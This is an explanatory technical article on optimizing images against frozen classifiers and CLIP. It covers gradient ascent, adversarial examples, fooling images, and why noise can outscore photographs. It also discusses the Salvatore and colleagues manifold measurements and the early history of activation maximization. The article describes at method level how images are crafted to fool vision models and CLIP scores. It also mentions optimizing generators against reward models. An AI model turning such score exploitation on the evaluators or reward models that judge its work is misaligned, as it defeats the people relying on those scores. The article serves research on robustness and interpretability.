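# What happens when images are optimized against frozen classifiers and CLIP

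## How an image is optimized against a fixed model

In image optimization against a fixed model, a program alters an image step by step so that a trained neural network, which stays unchanged, gives it a higher score. The score may measure how strongly the network assigns the label "banana" to the image, how well the image fits a sentence, or how much a typical viewer would like it. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) credits the core idea to a 2009 paper by Dumitru Erhan and colleagues, who wanted to know what the units inside a network respond to. Others have since used the technique to attack networks and to make pictures.

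A frozen network's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while an optimizer changes an image to raise the score the network gives it. If nothing else constrains the image, this usually produces a noise-like pattern that scores higher than real photographs but that people cannot recognize.

### Images and scores as numbers

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. Many image networks take a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, so their input is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which programs often rescale to run from 0 to 1. Any list of 150,528 numbers within that range is a valid input, whether or not the image looks like anything.

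An image classifier turns this list into one number per class. The networks in the early experiments learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and so have 1,000 outputs. The raw output for a class is its logit, which has no upper or lower limit. A function called softmax converts the logits $S_1, S_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to one:

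$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

A search can try to raise a class's logit or its probability, and the choice matters because the probability can rise without the logit changing. If a network has three classes with logits 5, 3 and 1, the top class has a probability of 0.87. If the other two logits fall by 4 each, that probability rises to 0.997, although the top logit is still 5. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximized the logit for this reason, and they found the images from maximizing the probability less visually prominent. Olah and colleagues also got better-looking images from logits, but they are less sure why. Their alternative guess is that softmax makes the optimization harder.

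CLIP, a model from OpenAI, has no fixed list of classes. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained two networks together on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. An image encoder maps an image to a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder maps a text to an embedding of the same length. Each training step took a batch of 32,768 pairs and adjusted both encoders so that the embeddings of true pairs pointed in similar directions, while those of the roughly one billion mismatched pairings pointed apart. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between the image embedding $g(x)$ and the text embedding $f(c)$:

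$$s(x, c) = \frac{g(x) \cdot f(c)}{\lVert g(x) \rVert \, \lVert f(c) \rVert}$$

A score of 1 would mean a perfect match and a score near 0 no relation, but in practice even good matches score far below 1. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) gives about 0.3 as the score for a well-fitting pair. It reports that the *Mona Lisa* scores 0.32 against its own title and artist and 0.16 against those of *The Last Supper*.

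CLIP can also serve as a classifier. The usual method, described in *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), multiplies each cosine by 100 and treats the results as logits. The two *Mona Lisa* scores become 32 and 16, and softmax converts that difference into odds of about nine million to one. An image can therefore have a CLIP probability close to 100 percent with an ordinary CLIP score.

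### The ascent loop

The standard method is gradient ascent on the image. The gradient is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each number in the image, and each entry gives the rate at which the score would change if that one value rose slightly. Back-propagation, the algorithm that also drives training, computes the whole list in a single backward pass through the network. The loop runs as follows:

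1. Choose a start image $x_0$, such as a uniform grey, random noise or a photograph.
2. Feed the current image $x_t$ to the frozen judge and read off the score $s(x_t)$.
3. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, $\nabla_x s(x_t)$.
4. Add a small multiple $\eta$ of the gradient to the image.
5. Clip every value that has left the valid range back to the nearest limit.
6. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds or at a target score.

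In one line:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x_t + \eta \, \nabla_x s(x_t)\big)$$

Published versions differ in the details. Simonyan and colleagues started from an all-zero image, which represented the average training photograph for their network, and maximized $S_c(x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert_2^2$. The second term penalizes extreme pixel values. Freiberger and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds from a random image. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, needed only 100 rounds, and they used a smooth function to keep pixel values in the valid range instead of clipping them.

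Gradients make it easier to optimize an image against a fixed model, but they aren't required. Someone who cannot see the model's weights can still try many altered images, keep the ones that score best and alter those again. Freiberger and colleagues ran this kind of evolutionary search for 18,000 iterations, with about 31 candidates in each. The resulting image scored at least as high as nearly every painting they compared it with, though its margin was much smaller than that of the gradient-based images.

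Training uses the same machinery with the roles exchanged. Writing $\theta$ for the weights, $y$ for the correct label and $L$ for the training error, the two updates are

$$\text{training: } \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta; x, y) \qquad\qquad \text{ascent: } x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla_x s(x; \theta)$$

Ascent changes the image while keeping the weights fixed, the reverse of training. A difference less obvious from the formulas is that training uses a label or caption $y$, supplied by a person or web page, and adjusts the weights whenever the network's output disagrees with it. Ascent has no such term, so if the score rises for a reason unrelated to bananas, nothing in the loop detects the mistake.

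### Adversarial examples and fooling images

Two kinds of image come out of this procedure, and writers sometimes use one name for both.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a model gives a wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the classifier assign $l$ to $x + r$ while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They got AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier, to label a set of assorted photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reduced the search to one step. They computed the gradient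 of the training error with respect to the pixels, kept only the sign of each entry, and moved every pixel value by the same tiny amount in that direction. The definition has hardly changed since, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that differs from a real one by a small, well-crafted perturbation and causes a wrong output.

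A fooling image is one that people cannot recognize but that a model assigns to a class with high confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune introduced the name in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). In one experiment, they started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and followed the gradient until the network assigned the target class a probability of 99.99 percent. The resulting images were mostly unrecognizable. Goodfellow and colleagues connect fooling images to the older idea of a "rubbish class" of inputs that belong to none of the categories.

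The correct label for an adversarial example is that of the photograph it came from, but the model assigns a different one. A fooling image has no correct label, so the best a classifier with a fixed list of classes could do is spread its probability almost evenly over all of them.

Adversarial examples and fooling images are made with nearly the same optimization loop. The search for an adversarial example starts at a real photograph and stays close to it, while the search for a fooling image can start anywhere and move any distance. Some cases fall in between. Freiberger and colleagues made one of their images from an existing picture, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 15 levels out of 255, a looser limit than most attacks use. The result still looks like an ordinary picture with some odd texture, yet it scores between 0.45 and 0.49 against the titles of ten famous paintings,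 none of which it shows. The method worked poorly when they tightened the limit to 10 levels or fewer. Raising the score for a single text seems to require less change. *FuseDream* (2021) describes a one-step attack that gives a natural image a much higher CLIP score while leaving it almost identical to the eye. Starting from a recognizable image therefore doesn't prevent the search from raising the score while leaving the picture largely as it was.

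### When a search counts as a failure

A search has failed when its result scores higher than real examples of the thing named, under the same judge, but people who look at the image do not see that thing.

The painting experiment meets both conditions. The ten real paintings score between 0.27 and 0.33 against their own titles. The image that Freiberger and colleagues made with unconstrained gradient steps scores 0.54 or 0.55 against all ten titles at once, and it does not look like any painting. Their random noise image scores below 0.2 on every title, so the optimized pattern is far from random, though it may look like noise. In a second test, they optimized one image for 25 ImageNet classes, and it outscored 99.92 percent of the validation photographs from those classes. *FoCLIP* (2025) reports fooling images that do even better on the same kind of comparison.

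The first condition is harder to apply to probabilities, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and a good photograph may already score close to that. Nguyen and colleagues evolved patterned images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and reached a median confidence of 88 percent, which they describe as similar to that of natural images. This is a serious error by the network, but the evolved images only match real photographs. Logits and CLIP scores can support the claim that an image "scores higher than a real photograph" much better than probabilities can.

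The second condition depends on who is looking and what they know. Nguyen and colleagues concede that many of their images contain some feature of the target class, such as the orange of a starfish against blue water, and that a viewer who has heard the label can often work out why the network chose it. Without the label, the viewer would not name the class. Researchers also describe similar images differently. Simonyan and colleagues presented their optimized images as understandable visualizations of each class. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the method with small changes, pushed the confidence to 99.99 percent and called most of the results unrecognizable. Part of the difference is in the images themselves, since Nguyen and colleagues found that a stronger penalty made the images more recognizable and lowered the confidence a little. The rest comes from the researchers' own judgment, and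 in most of this literature nobody else judged the images.

Researchers have three main remedies, and all of them work to some degree:

- Augmentations apply a random shift, rotation, rescaling or dose of noise to the image before each scoring step, so that a pattern gains little unless it keeps its score under small changes.
- Image priors favour images with the statistics of natural ones, as when Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, the Google post behind DeepDream, required neighbouring pixels to be correlated before their search for a "banana" gave good results.
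- Adversarially trained judges are models whose training included worst-case perturbed images, which, according to the research that *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) reviews, makes their gradients easier for people to interpret.

Augmentations and priors constrain the search for an image without changing the model that scores it, while adversarial training replaces that model. Practitioners often combine these methods, and they are still needed. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) notes that unconstrained pixel optimization can find patterns that exploit quirks of one model. To avoid them, its method uses random shifts, noise and an image built from layers at several resolutions.

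### What each kind of study can answer

The evidence on frozen judges comes from five kinds of work, and they answer different questions.

Theoretical work addresses why high-scoring noise should exist and how common it should be. It uses models simple enough to analyse, often linear ones, so it cannot by itself predict what a particular search on a particular network will find. Experiments that optimize images against real classifiers and CLIP are the best source on how far the score rises and which remedies change the outcome. They provide only weak evidence on whether people recognize the resulting images, for the reason given earlier.

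To fill that gap, researchers show the images to people who had no part in making them and count how often those people pick the same class as the model. These counts can show whether the second condition of the test is met, but only for the images shown and the question asked.

A fourth group of studies optimizes the weights of an image generator instead of the pixels of an image. The frozen model is a reward model, a network trained to predict which images people prefer. These experiments can show whether the score still diverges from people's preferences when every image comes from a generator that already produces plausible pictures.

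Finally, some writers argue by analogy from images to learned judges of other things, such as plans or values. The analogy can point to a mechanism worth looking for in those judges, but it is not a measurement of them. It is stronger the more they resemble a network that takes in 150,528 freely adjustable numbers and returns a score.

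## Why noise can score higher than a photograph

Noise can score higher than a photograph, even though the classifier was trained on photographs. Researchers have offered several explanations, and most of them can be true at once. Some address why nothing steers the search away from noise, and others address why noise would score well in the first place.

### The term that the search leaves out

Someone who asks for a picture of a banana wants an image that is probable among pictures of bananas. Write this as $p(x|y)$, with $x$ for the image and $y$ for the class. A classifier supplies the reverse, $p(y|x)$, the probability of the class given the image. Bayes' rule connects the two:

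$$\log p(x|y) = \log p(y|x) + \log p(x) - \log p(y)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the image, so a search can omit it. The middle term, $\log p(x)$, measures how plausible $x$ is as an image of anything. Gradient ascent on a classifier's probability raises $\log p(y|x)$ but leaves out $\log p(x)$.

The omitted term, $\log p(x)$, is by far the larger one. Raising the probability of "banana" from 0.9 to 0.9999 adds only about 0.15 bits to $\log p(y|x)$. File sizes give a rough idea of $\log p(x)$, because an ideal compressor stores probable images in fewer bits. No compressor can shrink random noise, so a noise image with 150,528 eight-bit values takes up about 1.2 million bits. If a lossless format halves the size of a typical photograph, the photograph's $\log p(x)$ is about 600,000 bits higher than the noise's. A search that counted both terms would hardly ever accept noise in exchange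 for a little more confidence.

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, turned the identity into an update rule with three adjustable step sizes:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \nabla_x \log p(x_t) + \epsilon_2 \nabla_x \log p(y|x_t) + N(0, \epsilon_3^2)$$

The $\epsilon_1$ term moves the image toward a more typical image of any kind, the $\epsilon_2$ term raises the confidence in the chosen class, and the random term adds variety. Methods that produce fooling images have the setting (0, 1, 0), which leaves out the $\epsilon_1$ term. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, describes this omission as a uniform $p(x)$, under which all images are equally likely. A penalty on extreme pixel values, such as the one Simonyan and colleagues used, amounts to a Gaussian prior. This is a poor substitute for $p(x)$ because it depends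 only on the sum of the squared pixel values, so a photograph gets the same penalty after its pixels are shuffled into random order.

Bayes' rule explains why the search doesn't favour plausible images, but not why implausible ones score well. If a classifier spread its probability evenly over all 1,000 classes whenever the input was noise, ascent could not end at noise, even without the $\log p(x)$ term. So $p(y|x)$ must also be wrong on such images.

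### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues traced the problem to many small changes adding up. If a linear scorer has $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, and someone changes each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes by only $\epsilon$.

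As an example, take a scorer that multiplies each of 150,528 pixel values by a weight of either +1/388 or −1/388 and adds up the results. (388 is the square root of 150,528, so the list of weights has a length of one.) Suppose that the pixel values vary independently of one another with a standard deviation of 0.25. Most of their variations cancel in the sum, and the score also has a standard deviation of 0.25. Now raise every pixel value that has a positive weight by 2/255, and lower all the others by the same amount. None of these changes cancel, and the score rises by

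$$150{,}528 \times \frac{1}{388} \times \frac{2}{255} \approx 3.04$$

This is about 12 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of a million unaltered images would be only about 5 standard deviations above the average.

In general, the shift is $\epsilon\sqrt{n}/\sigma$ standard deviations, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a pixel. The same change to a 32 by 32 pixel image would move the score by only 1.7 standard deviations. Without the limit of 2/255, a search can start from uniform grey and push every value to 0 or 1, which raises the score by 194, or 776 standard deviations. If the signs of the weights have no spatial pattern, the result is coloured speckle.

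The example depends on the independence assumption, which is false for photographs because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. How much this matters depends on the weights:

- If the signs are random, the standard deviation of the score stays near 0.25 on average, and the shift is still about 12 standard deviations.
- If all weights have the same sign and all pixels brighten and darken together, the score has a standard deviation of 97. The shift of 3.04 is then negligible.
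- If neighbouring weights have opposite signs, similar neighbours cancel out in a photograph. The score hardly varies between photographs, and a shift of 3.04 amounts to far more than 12 standard deviations.

With realistic images, then, the argument is strongest for scorers that respond to fine detail, in which photographs vary little. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) proposed a similar alternative, in which a classifier's decision boundary can tilt until it lies close to the data along directions in which the data hardly vary. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) cites Tanay and Griffin as arguing that linearity is not a sufficient explanation. It adds another objection, that attacks with many small steps work better than single-step attacks. The extra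 steps would gain nothing on a truly linear model, so the curvature of real networks must matter too.

A large shift in the score can also be correct. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, works through the case where both the classifier and the correct labelling are linear. If their weights point in the same direction, a change that moves an image far enough across the classifier's boundary can also change the correct answer. Adversarial examples exist if the image is closer to the classifier's boundary than to the true boundary, or if the two sets of weights point in clearly different directions. High dimension therefore explains why the score is easy to move, but not why the classifier's direction differs from the one people would use.

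### What training leaves undetermined

One possible reason for the difference is that training doesn't fix the direction. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) proved a version of this for logits. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 5, 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as 105, 103 and 101. Adding the same arbitrary function $g(x)$ of the image to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities, training error and accuracy unchanged, but it changes the gradient of each logit by $\nabla_x g(x)$, which can be anything.

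Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built such a network from VGG19, a standard ImageNet classifier. They summed the activations at the top-left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. They then computed heatmaps of the image regions that contributed to a class. The heatmaps based on logits shifted to the upper left corner for both the soccer ball and maze classes, while those based on probabilities did not change. Further training would not repair the network, because the training error has zero gradient with respect to the added term. Gradient ascent on any logit would presumably also increase the activity in that corner.

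The proof does not extend to ascent on $\log p(y|x)$, because the added function cancels there. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) cites the result as a reason to distrust the gradient of $\log p(y|x)$. But the proof in its appendix adds $g(x)$ to the outputs before softmax and shows that the training error, $-\log p(y|x)$, stays the same for every image and label. Its gradient therefore stays the same too.

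For $\log p(y|x)$, Srinivas and Fleuret offer a weaker argument. Adding a fine ripple $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ to the training error changes the error by at most $\epsilon$, but can change each entry of the gradient by as much as $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, each gradient entry can change by up to 10. Ripples like these could send a search in odd directions, but they cannot explain a high score, because climbing from trough to crest gains only 0.002. A simpler reason $p(y|x)$ can be badly wrong on noise is that the training error is an average over photographs, so it doesn't depend on the network's output for a noise image.

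Only experiments can show how much this freedom affects real networks. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that the gradients of ordinary classifiers have a good deal of visible structure, which is puzzling if training leaves them unconstrained. They suggest treating each logit as the logarithm of a density implicit in the network, $p(x|y) \propto e^{S_y(x)}$. On this reading, ascent on a logit does include an untrained version of the missing $p(x)$. In a test on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, an ordinary network assigned a higher density to photographs with added noise than to the clean originals.

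They then trained three variants of the network. One had an extra training term that pulled the implicit density toward the data (score matching), another had a term that pushed it away, and the third penalized large gradients. They ran gradient ascent from random inputs on the logits of the original network and the three variants, then gave the resulting images to a separately trained classifier.

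| Network | Accuracy on photographs | Ascent images that the second classifier assigned to the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Density pushed away from the data | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Density pulled toward the data | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |

Two networks that differ by less than two points in accuracy can thus differ almost fivefold in this measure, so accuracy on photographs is a poor predictor of what ascent will find. However, the second check on the images used another network rather than a person, and none of the images looked realistic.

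### Checkerboards from strided layers

Part of the noise comes from the network's architecture. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues report that every strided convolution and every pooling layer adds a checkerboard pattern to the gradient magnitudes during back-propagation. A convolution slides a small filter across the image, and a strided one moves it by more than one pixel at a time. If the filter is three pixels wide and moves two pixels per step, every second pixel in a row falls under two filter positions and the pixels between them under only one. In two dimensions, a pixel falls under four, two or one. A pixel's gradient is the sum of the contributions from every position that covers it, so pixels covered by more positions tend to get larger gradients, and ascent changes them faster. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block, has a more extreme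 effect because it sends the whole gradient to that value and none to the rest.

This explains the noise's texture better than its score. Uneven gradients change how fast the search moves each pixel, and so which peak in the score it reaches, but Olah and colleagues note that rescaling the gradient doesn't change where the peaks are. They call these layers an important part of the cause and say they don't fully understand the rest.

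Noise can also score high when the network covers all pixels evenly. ViT-B/32, one of the CLIP encoders that Salvatore and colleagues tested, splits the image into separate 32-by-32-pixel blocks, so each pixel enters the network exactly once. Ascent from noise still produced noise-like images with about twice the CLIP score of ordinary photographs.

### Patterns that do predict the label

In Salvatore and colleagues' summary, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) argues that classifiers rely on "non-robust features", signals in the image that people cannot perceive but that are highly predictive of the label. Using these features makes a classifier more accurate on real photographs. This view differs from the explanations so far, which treat the classifier's response to noise as an accident. Kawar and colleagues cite a related 2019 result by Tsipras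 and colleagues, who showed on synthetic data that ordinary training can easily produce a classifier that relies on many weakly correlated features.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an image yields 10,000 independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1. Each measurement averages 0.05 in photographs of cats and −0.05 in photographs of dogs, so any single one identifies the animal only 52 percent of the time. The sum of all the measurements averages 500 for cats, with a standard deviation of only 100. A typical cat therefore lies 5 standard deviations above zero, and the sum is almost never wrong. Lowering each measurement by 0.1, far too little to stand out in any one of them, turns a typical cat into a typical dog. Raising each by 1 puts the image about 105 standard deviations above zero, higher than any photograph of a cat.

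This explanation gives a reason, missing from the linear argument, why an accurate classifier would learn a direction that people don't use. It is more convincing for images close to photographs than for images far from them, because the signals predict the label among photographs but may not mean anything in an image that contains no animal.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features cannot be the only cause. When a classifier is harder to fool, they say, it ignores certain features, but the whole set of images it confidently assigns to a class also becomes lower-dimensional. The strength of this objection depends on how they measured that set.

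### The set of images that a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues call this set the perceptual manifold of a class. For a classifier, it contains every image with a class probability above a threshold:

$$\mathrm{PM}_c = \{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c|x) > p_0\}$$

$D$ is the number of pixel values in an image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. The threshold was 0.9 for CIFAR-10 and 0.8 for ImageNet. For CLIP, the set contains every image with a CLIP score of at least 0.6 against a given text.

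To draw a sample from the set, they started with an image whose values were each chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then ran the usual ascent loop on $\log p(c|x)$ until the image passed the threshold. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, they repeated this up to a million times per class. They then estimated the dimension of the samples in two ways.

The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal directions:

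$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in 50 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 50. The other measure, two nearest neighbours, divides the distance from each sample to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. In high dimensions, these distances are almost the same, so values close to 1 indicate a high dimension. This method underestimates the dimension unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension, and the estimates were still rising at a million samples. The results for the networks are therefore lower bounds.

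| Model | Pixel values | Participation ratio, accepted images | Two nearest neighbours, accepted images | Participation ratio, photographs | Two nearest neighbours, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 | about 10 | about 20 |
| CLIP with small images, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | at least 412 | 10 | 21 |
| CLIP at full size | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 | about 20 | about 45 |
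| ImageNet classifier | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not measured | about 20 | not measured |

A matching photograph has a CLIP score of about 0.3, roughly half the threshold of 0.6. White noise scores about 0.25 against a vague text such as "an image of a cat" and about 0.17 against long, specific texts. A matching photograph can therefore score as little as 0.05 higher than noise, while ascent from noise raises the score by at least 0.35.

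Salvatore and colleagues also ran the search with the gibberish text "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The resulting set had a dimension statistically indistinguishable from those of the sets for real descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and the samples for both looked like noise. No photograph matches the gibberish, but the text encoder still turns it into an embedding, and the search can find images whose embeddings point in the same direction. A high CLIP score reached by ascent is therefore not evidence that the text describes anything.

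Salvatore and colleagues use these measurements to explain adversarial examples. Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so networks must accept exponentially many images that people would reject. A set this large would pass close to every point in image space, so any photograph would be close to an image that the network accepts as any other class.

They tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers, many of them adversarially trained to resist attack. The dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, where robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after an attack that may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, still far above the ratio of about 10 for photographs. As the dimension fell, the squared distance from a random start image to the accepted set grew from near zero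 to about 600. The squared distance between two random images is 512.

Only the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks produced samples that the researchers could recognize. For a network with 71 percent robust accuracy, these were the horse, dog and deer classes, with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. At 43 percent robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, and no sample was recognizable.

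### What samples that start as noise can measure

Each of these samples is the endpoint of a search that started from noise, so they are a poor guide to the whole set. The set also contains every photograph that the network classifies correctly with high confidence, but the sampling method would almost never produce one. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurements starting from photographs and found slightly shorter distances that followed the same pattern, but they report no dimension for those runs.

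A more serious problem is that the search stops as soon as it passes the threshold. If a small change is enough to make a network confident, the final image is almost the same as the starting noise, and the samples are spread out in nearly the same way as that noise. A million uniformly random images would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, and the measured value for the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier is about 3,060. For full-size images, a million random images would give about 131,000, which is also close to the values for CLIP and ImageNet. The samples from ordinary classifiers also have the frequency spectrum of white noise, which has equal power at all spatial frequencies, whereas the power in photographs falls roughly with the square of the frequency. These results suggest that the figure of 3,060 mostly describes the starting images.

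The same problem affects the trend across the 18 networks. Dimension and distance come from the same kind of search, and a search that moves only a short way must leave the participation ratio high, so part of the correlation between them is built into the method. The low values are more informative, because a drop from about 3,060 to 250 means the search changed the images a great deal and in similar ways. But that drop doesn't rule out non-robust features as the cause, because a classifier that no longer responds to thousands of weak signals would also force the search to make larger changes along fewer directions.

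The inference from dimension to volume is even weaker, because the participation ratio stays the same when a set shrinks. A cube with sides of 0.1 in 3,072 dimensions has the full dimension but fills only $10^{-3072}$ of the space of valid images. At most one class can have a probability above 0.9, so the ten accepted sets for CIFAR-10 do not overlap and occupy at most a tenth of the space on average. Nearly all white noise also scores far below CLIP's threshold of 0.6, so it lies outside the accepted set.

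A simplified model in the paper leads to the same conclusion. It replaces the accepted set with an ellipsoid of dimension $d$ and typical radius $R$ in a space of dimension $D$, and gives the expected squared distance from a random image as

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left(0, \sqrt{d/6} - R\right)^2$$

Salvatore and colleagues used radii between 6 and 30, and the squared distance in their simulation fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. With a radius of 1, the formula gives a squared distance of about 468 even at full dimension, so a set must be wide as well as high-dimensional to come close to every point.

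The measured distances support the central claim better than the dimensions do. If almost every random CIFAR-sized image has an accepted image within a squared distance of 50, then balls of that size centred on the accepted images cover almost all of the space. Each ball covers so little that this would take more than $10^{850}$ accepted images. There would therefore be exponentially many noise images that the network accepts and people do not, even though they fill only a small share of the space.

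### Telling the causes apart

Theory alone cannot show which of these causes dominates in a real network. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on why adversarial examples exist. All the explanations predict that an unconstrained search will end in something like noise, so finding noise does not favour one over another.

Experiments that change the network tend to change several possible causes at once. Adversarial training alters the gradients, the features the classifier relies on and the distance to the accepted set. Srinivas and Fleuret made a smaller change by testing a gradient penalty on a fixed architecture, but smaller gradients also weaken the combined effect of many small changes, so the penalty's success has more than one possible explanation. Changing the search instead of the network avoids this problem but supports a narrower conclusion. If an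 image prior makes the results recognizable, the missing $\log p(x)$ clearly mattered, but the network still gives every noise image the same score as before.

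## Fooling images and DeepDream

The first researchers to optimize images this way wanted to see what a network had learned. Their earliest results, on very small images, were fairly readable. About five years later, other researchers ran similar searches on much larger networks and began studying unreadable images in their own right.

### From hidden units to whole classes

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, called their method activation maximization. They picked one unit inside a trained network and looked for the image that activated it most:

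$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x \rVert = \rho} h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

Here $h_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ in layer $j$, $\theta$ is the frozen weights, and $\rho$ is the average norm of the training images. After each gradient step, they rescaled the image to that norm so the search could not raise the activation just by increasing the contrast.

The images were either handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels or patches of natural scenes of 12 by 12. Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random starts for each unit, and most runs ended at roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because the function was so complicated that the runs could easily have stopped at nine different peaks. Some of the patterns for third-layer units looked like rough digits. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the runs no longer ended at the same pattern, and they suspected that the method had worked only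 because the images were so simple. The larger patches had 400 values, less than 0.3 percent of the 150,528 in a typical ImageNet input.

One of their two networks could also generate images, so they compared the ascent images with samples drawn while the chosen unit was switched on. The samples looked like whole digits, while the ascent images looked more like parts of digits. They thought the parts might show more accurately what the unit does. But the $\log p(x)$ term could also explain the difference, because only sampling includes it.

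Those networks had learned without labels, so nobody knew in advance what a unit represented. Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to an ImageNet classifier, in which each output unit corresponds to a named class. Each of their images combines several aspects of a class. Nguyen and colleagues later identified dog faces, fox ears and cup handles in these images, and noted that the original paper did not report the network's confidence.

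Adversarial examples took longer to reach print. In an interview with Scale AI, Christian Szegedy recalls that he discovered them in 2011 and set the work aside for almost two years. Wojciech Zaremba then proposed a joint paper on odd properties of neural networks. Several colleagues withdrew their contributions, which left the paper mostly about adversarial examples. Szegedy and his remaining colleagues also found no distinction between individual high-level units and random combinations of them, which casts doubt on the study of single units.

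Earlier work had also fooled trained models. Goodfellow (2016) starts a timeline of such attacks with one on spam filters in 2004, and credits the 2013 paper with fooling ImageNet classifiers using imperceptible changes to images.

### Evolving images without gradients

Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to produce pictures that people would recognize. PicBreeder, a website where users evolved images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, gave them some reason for optimism. When the researchers gave some of these images to AlexNet, its top label was often related to the name the users had chosen. In their own experiments, they also evolved images, but selected them by a network's confidence instead of users' choices.

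Their program stored the best image so far for each class. In each round, it picked a stored image at random, changed it slightly and ran the result through the network. If the new image scored higher than the stored one for any class, it replaced that image, so an image evolved for one class could become the ancestor of an image for another.

They stored the images in two ways. A direct encoding stores every pixel value separately and starts from random noise. An indirect encoding, the one PicBreeder used, stores a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Each part of this network affects many pixels, so the images tend to be regular. A sine function, for example, repeats a motif across the image, and a Gaussian makes the left half mirror the right.

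| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (handwritten digits) | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (handwritten digits) | Indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

LeNet, a small digit classifier, was easy to fool. With the direct encoding, every run took fewer than 50 generations to produce, for each digit, an unrecognizable image that LeNet classified as that digit with 99.99 percent confidence. The indirect encoding produced more regular images, which sometimes hinted at the digit, such as vertical bars for a 1.

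AlexNet was harder to fool with noise, and the direct encoding reached 99 percent confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 classes. The indirect encoding did much better with a quarter as many generations. For comparison, AlexNet's median confidence is 86.7 percent on photographs it classifies correctly and 60.3 percent across all 50,000 validation photographs.

The search did worst on dogs and cats, which ImageNet divides into many breeds. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to recognize these animals better because it was trained on more photographs of them. They also suggest that an image that scores highly for one breed of spaniel may score highly for another, so softmax splits the probability between them. If the second explanation is right, the logit for the chosen breed could have been high even though the confidence was low.

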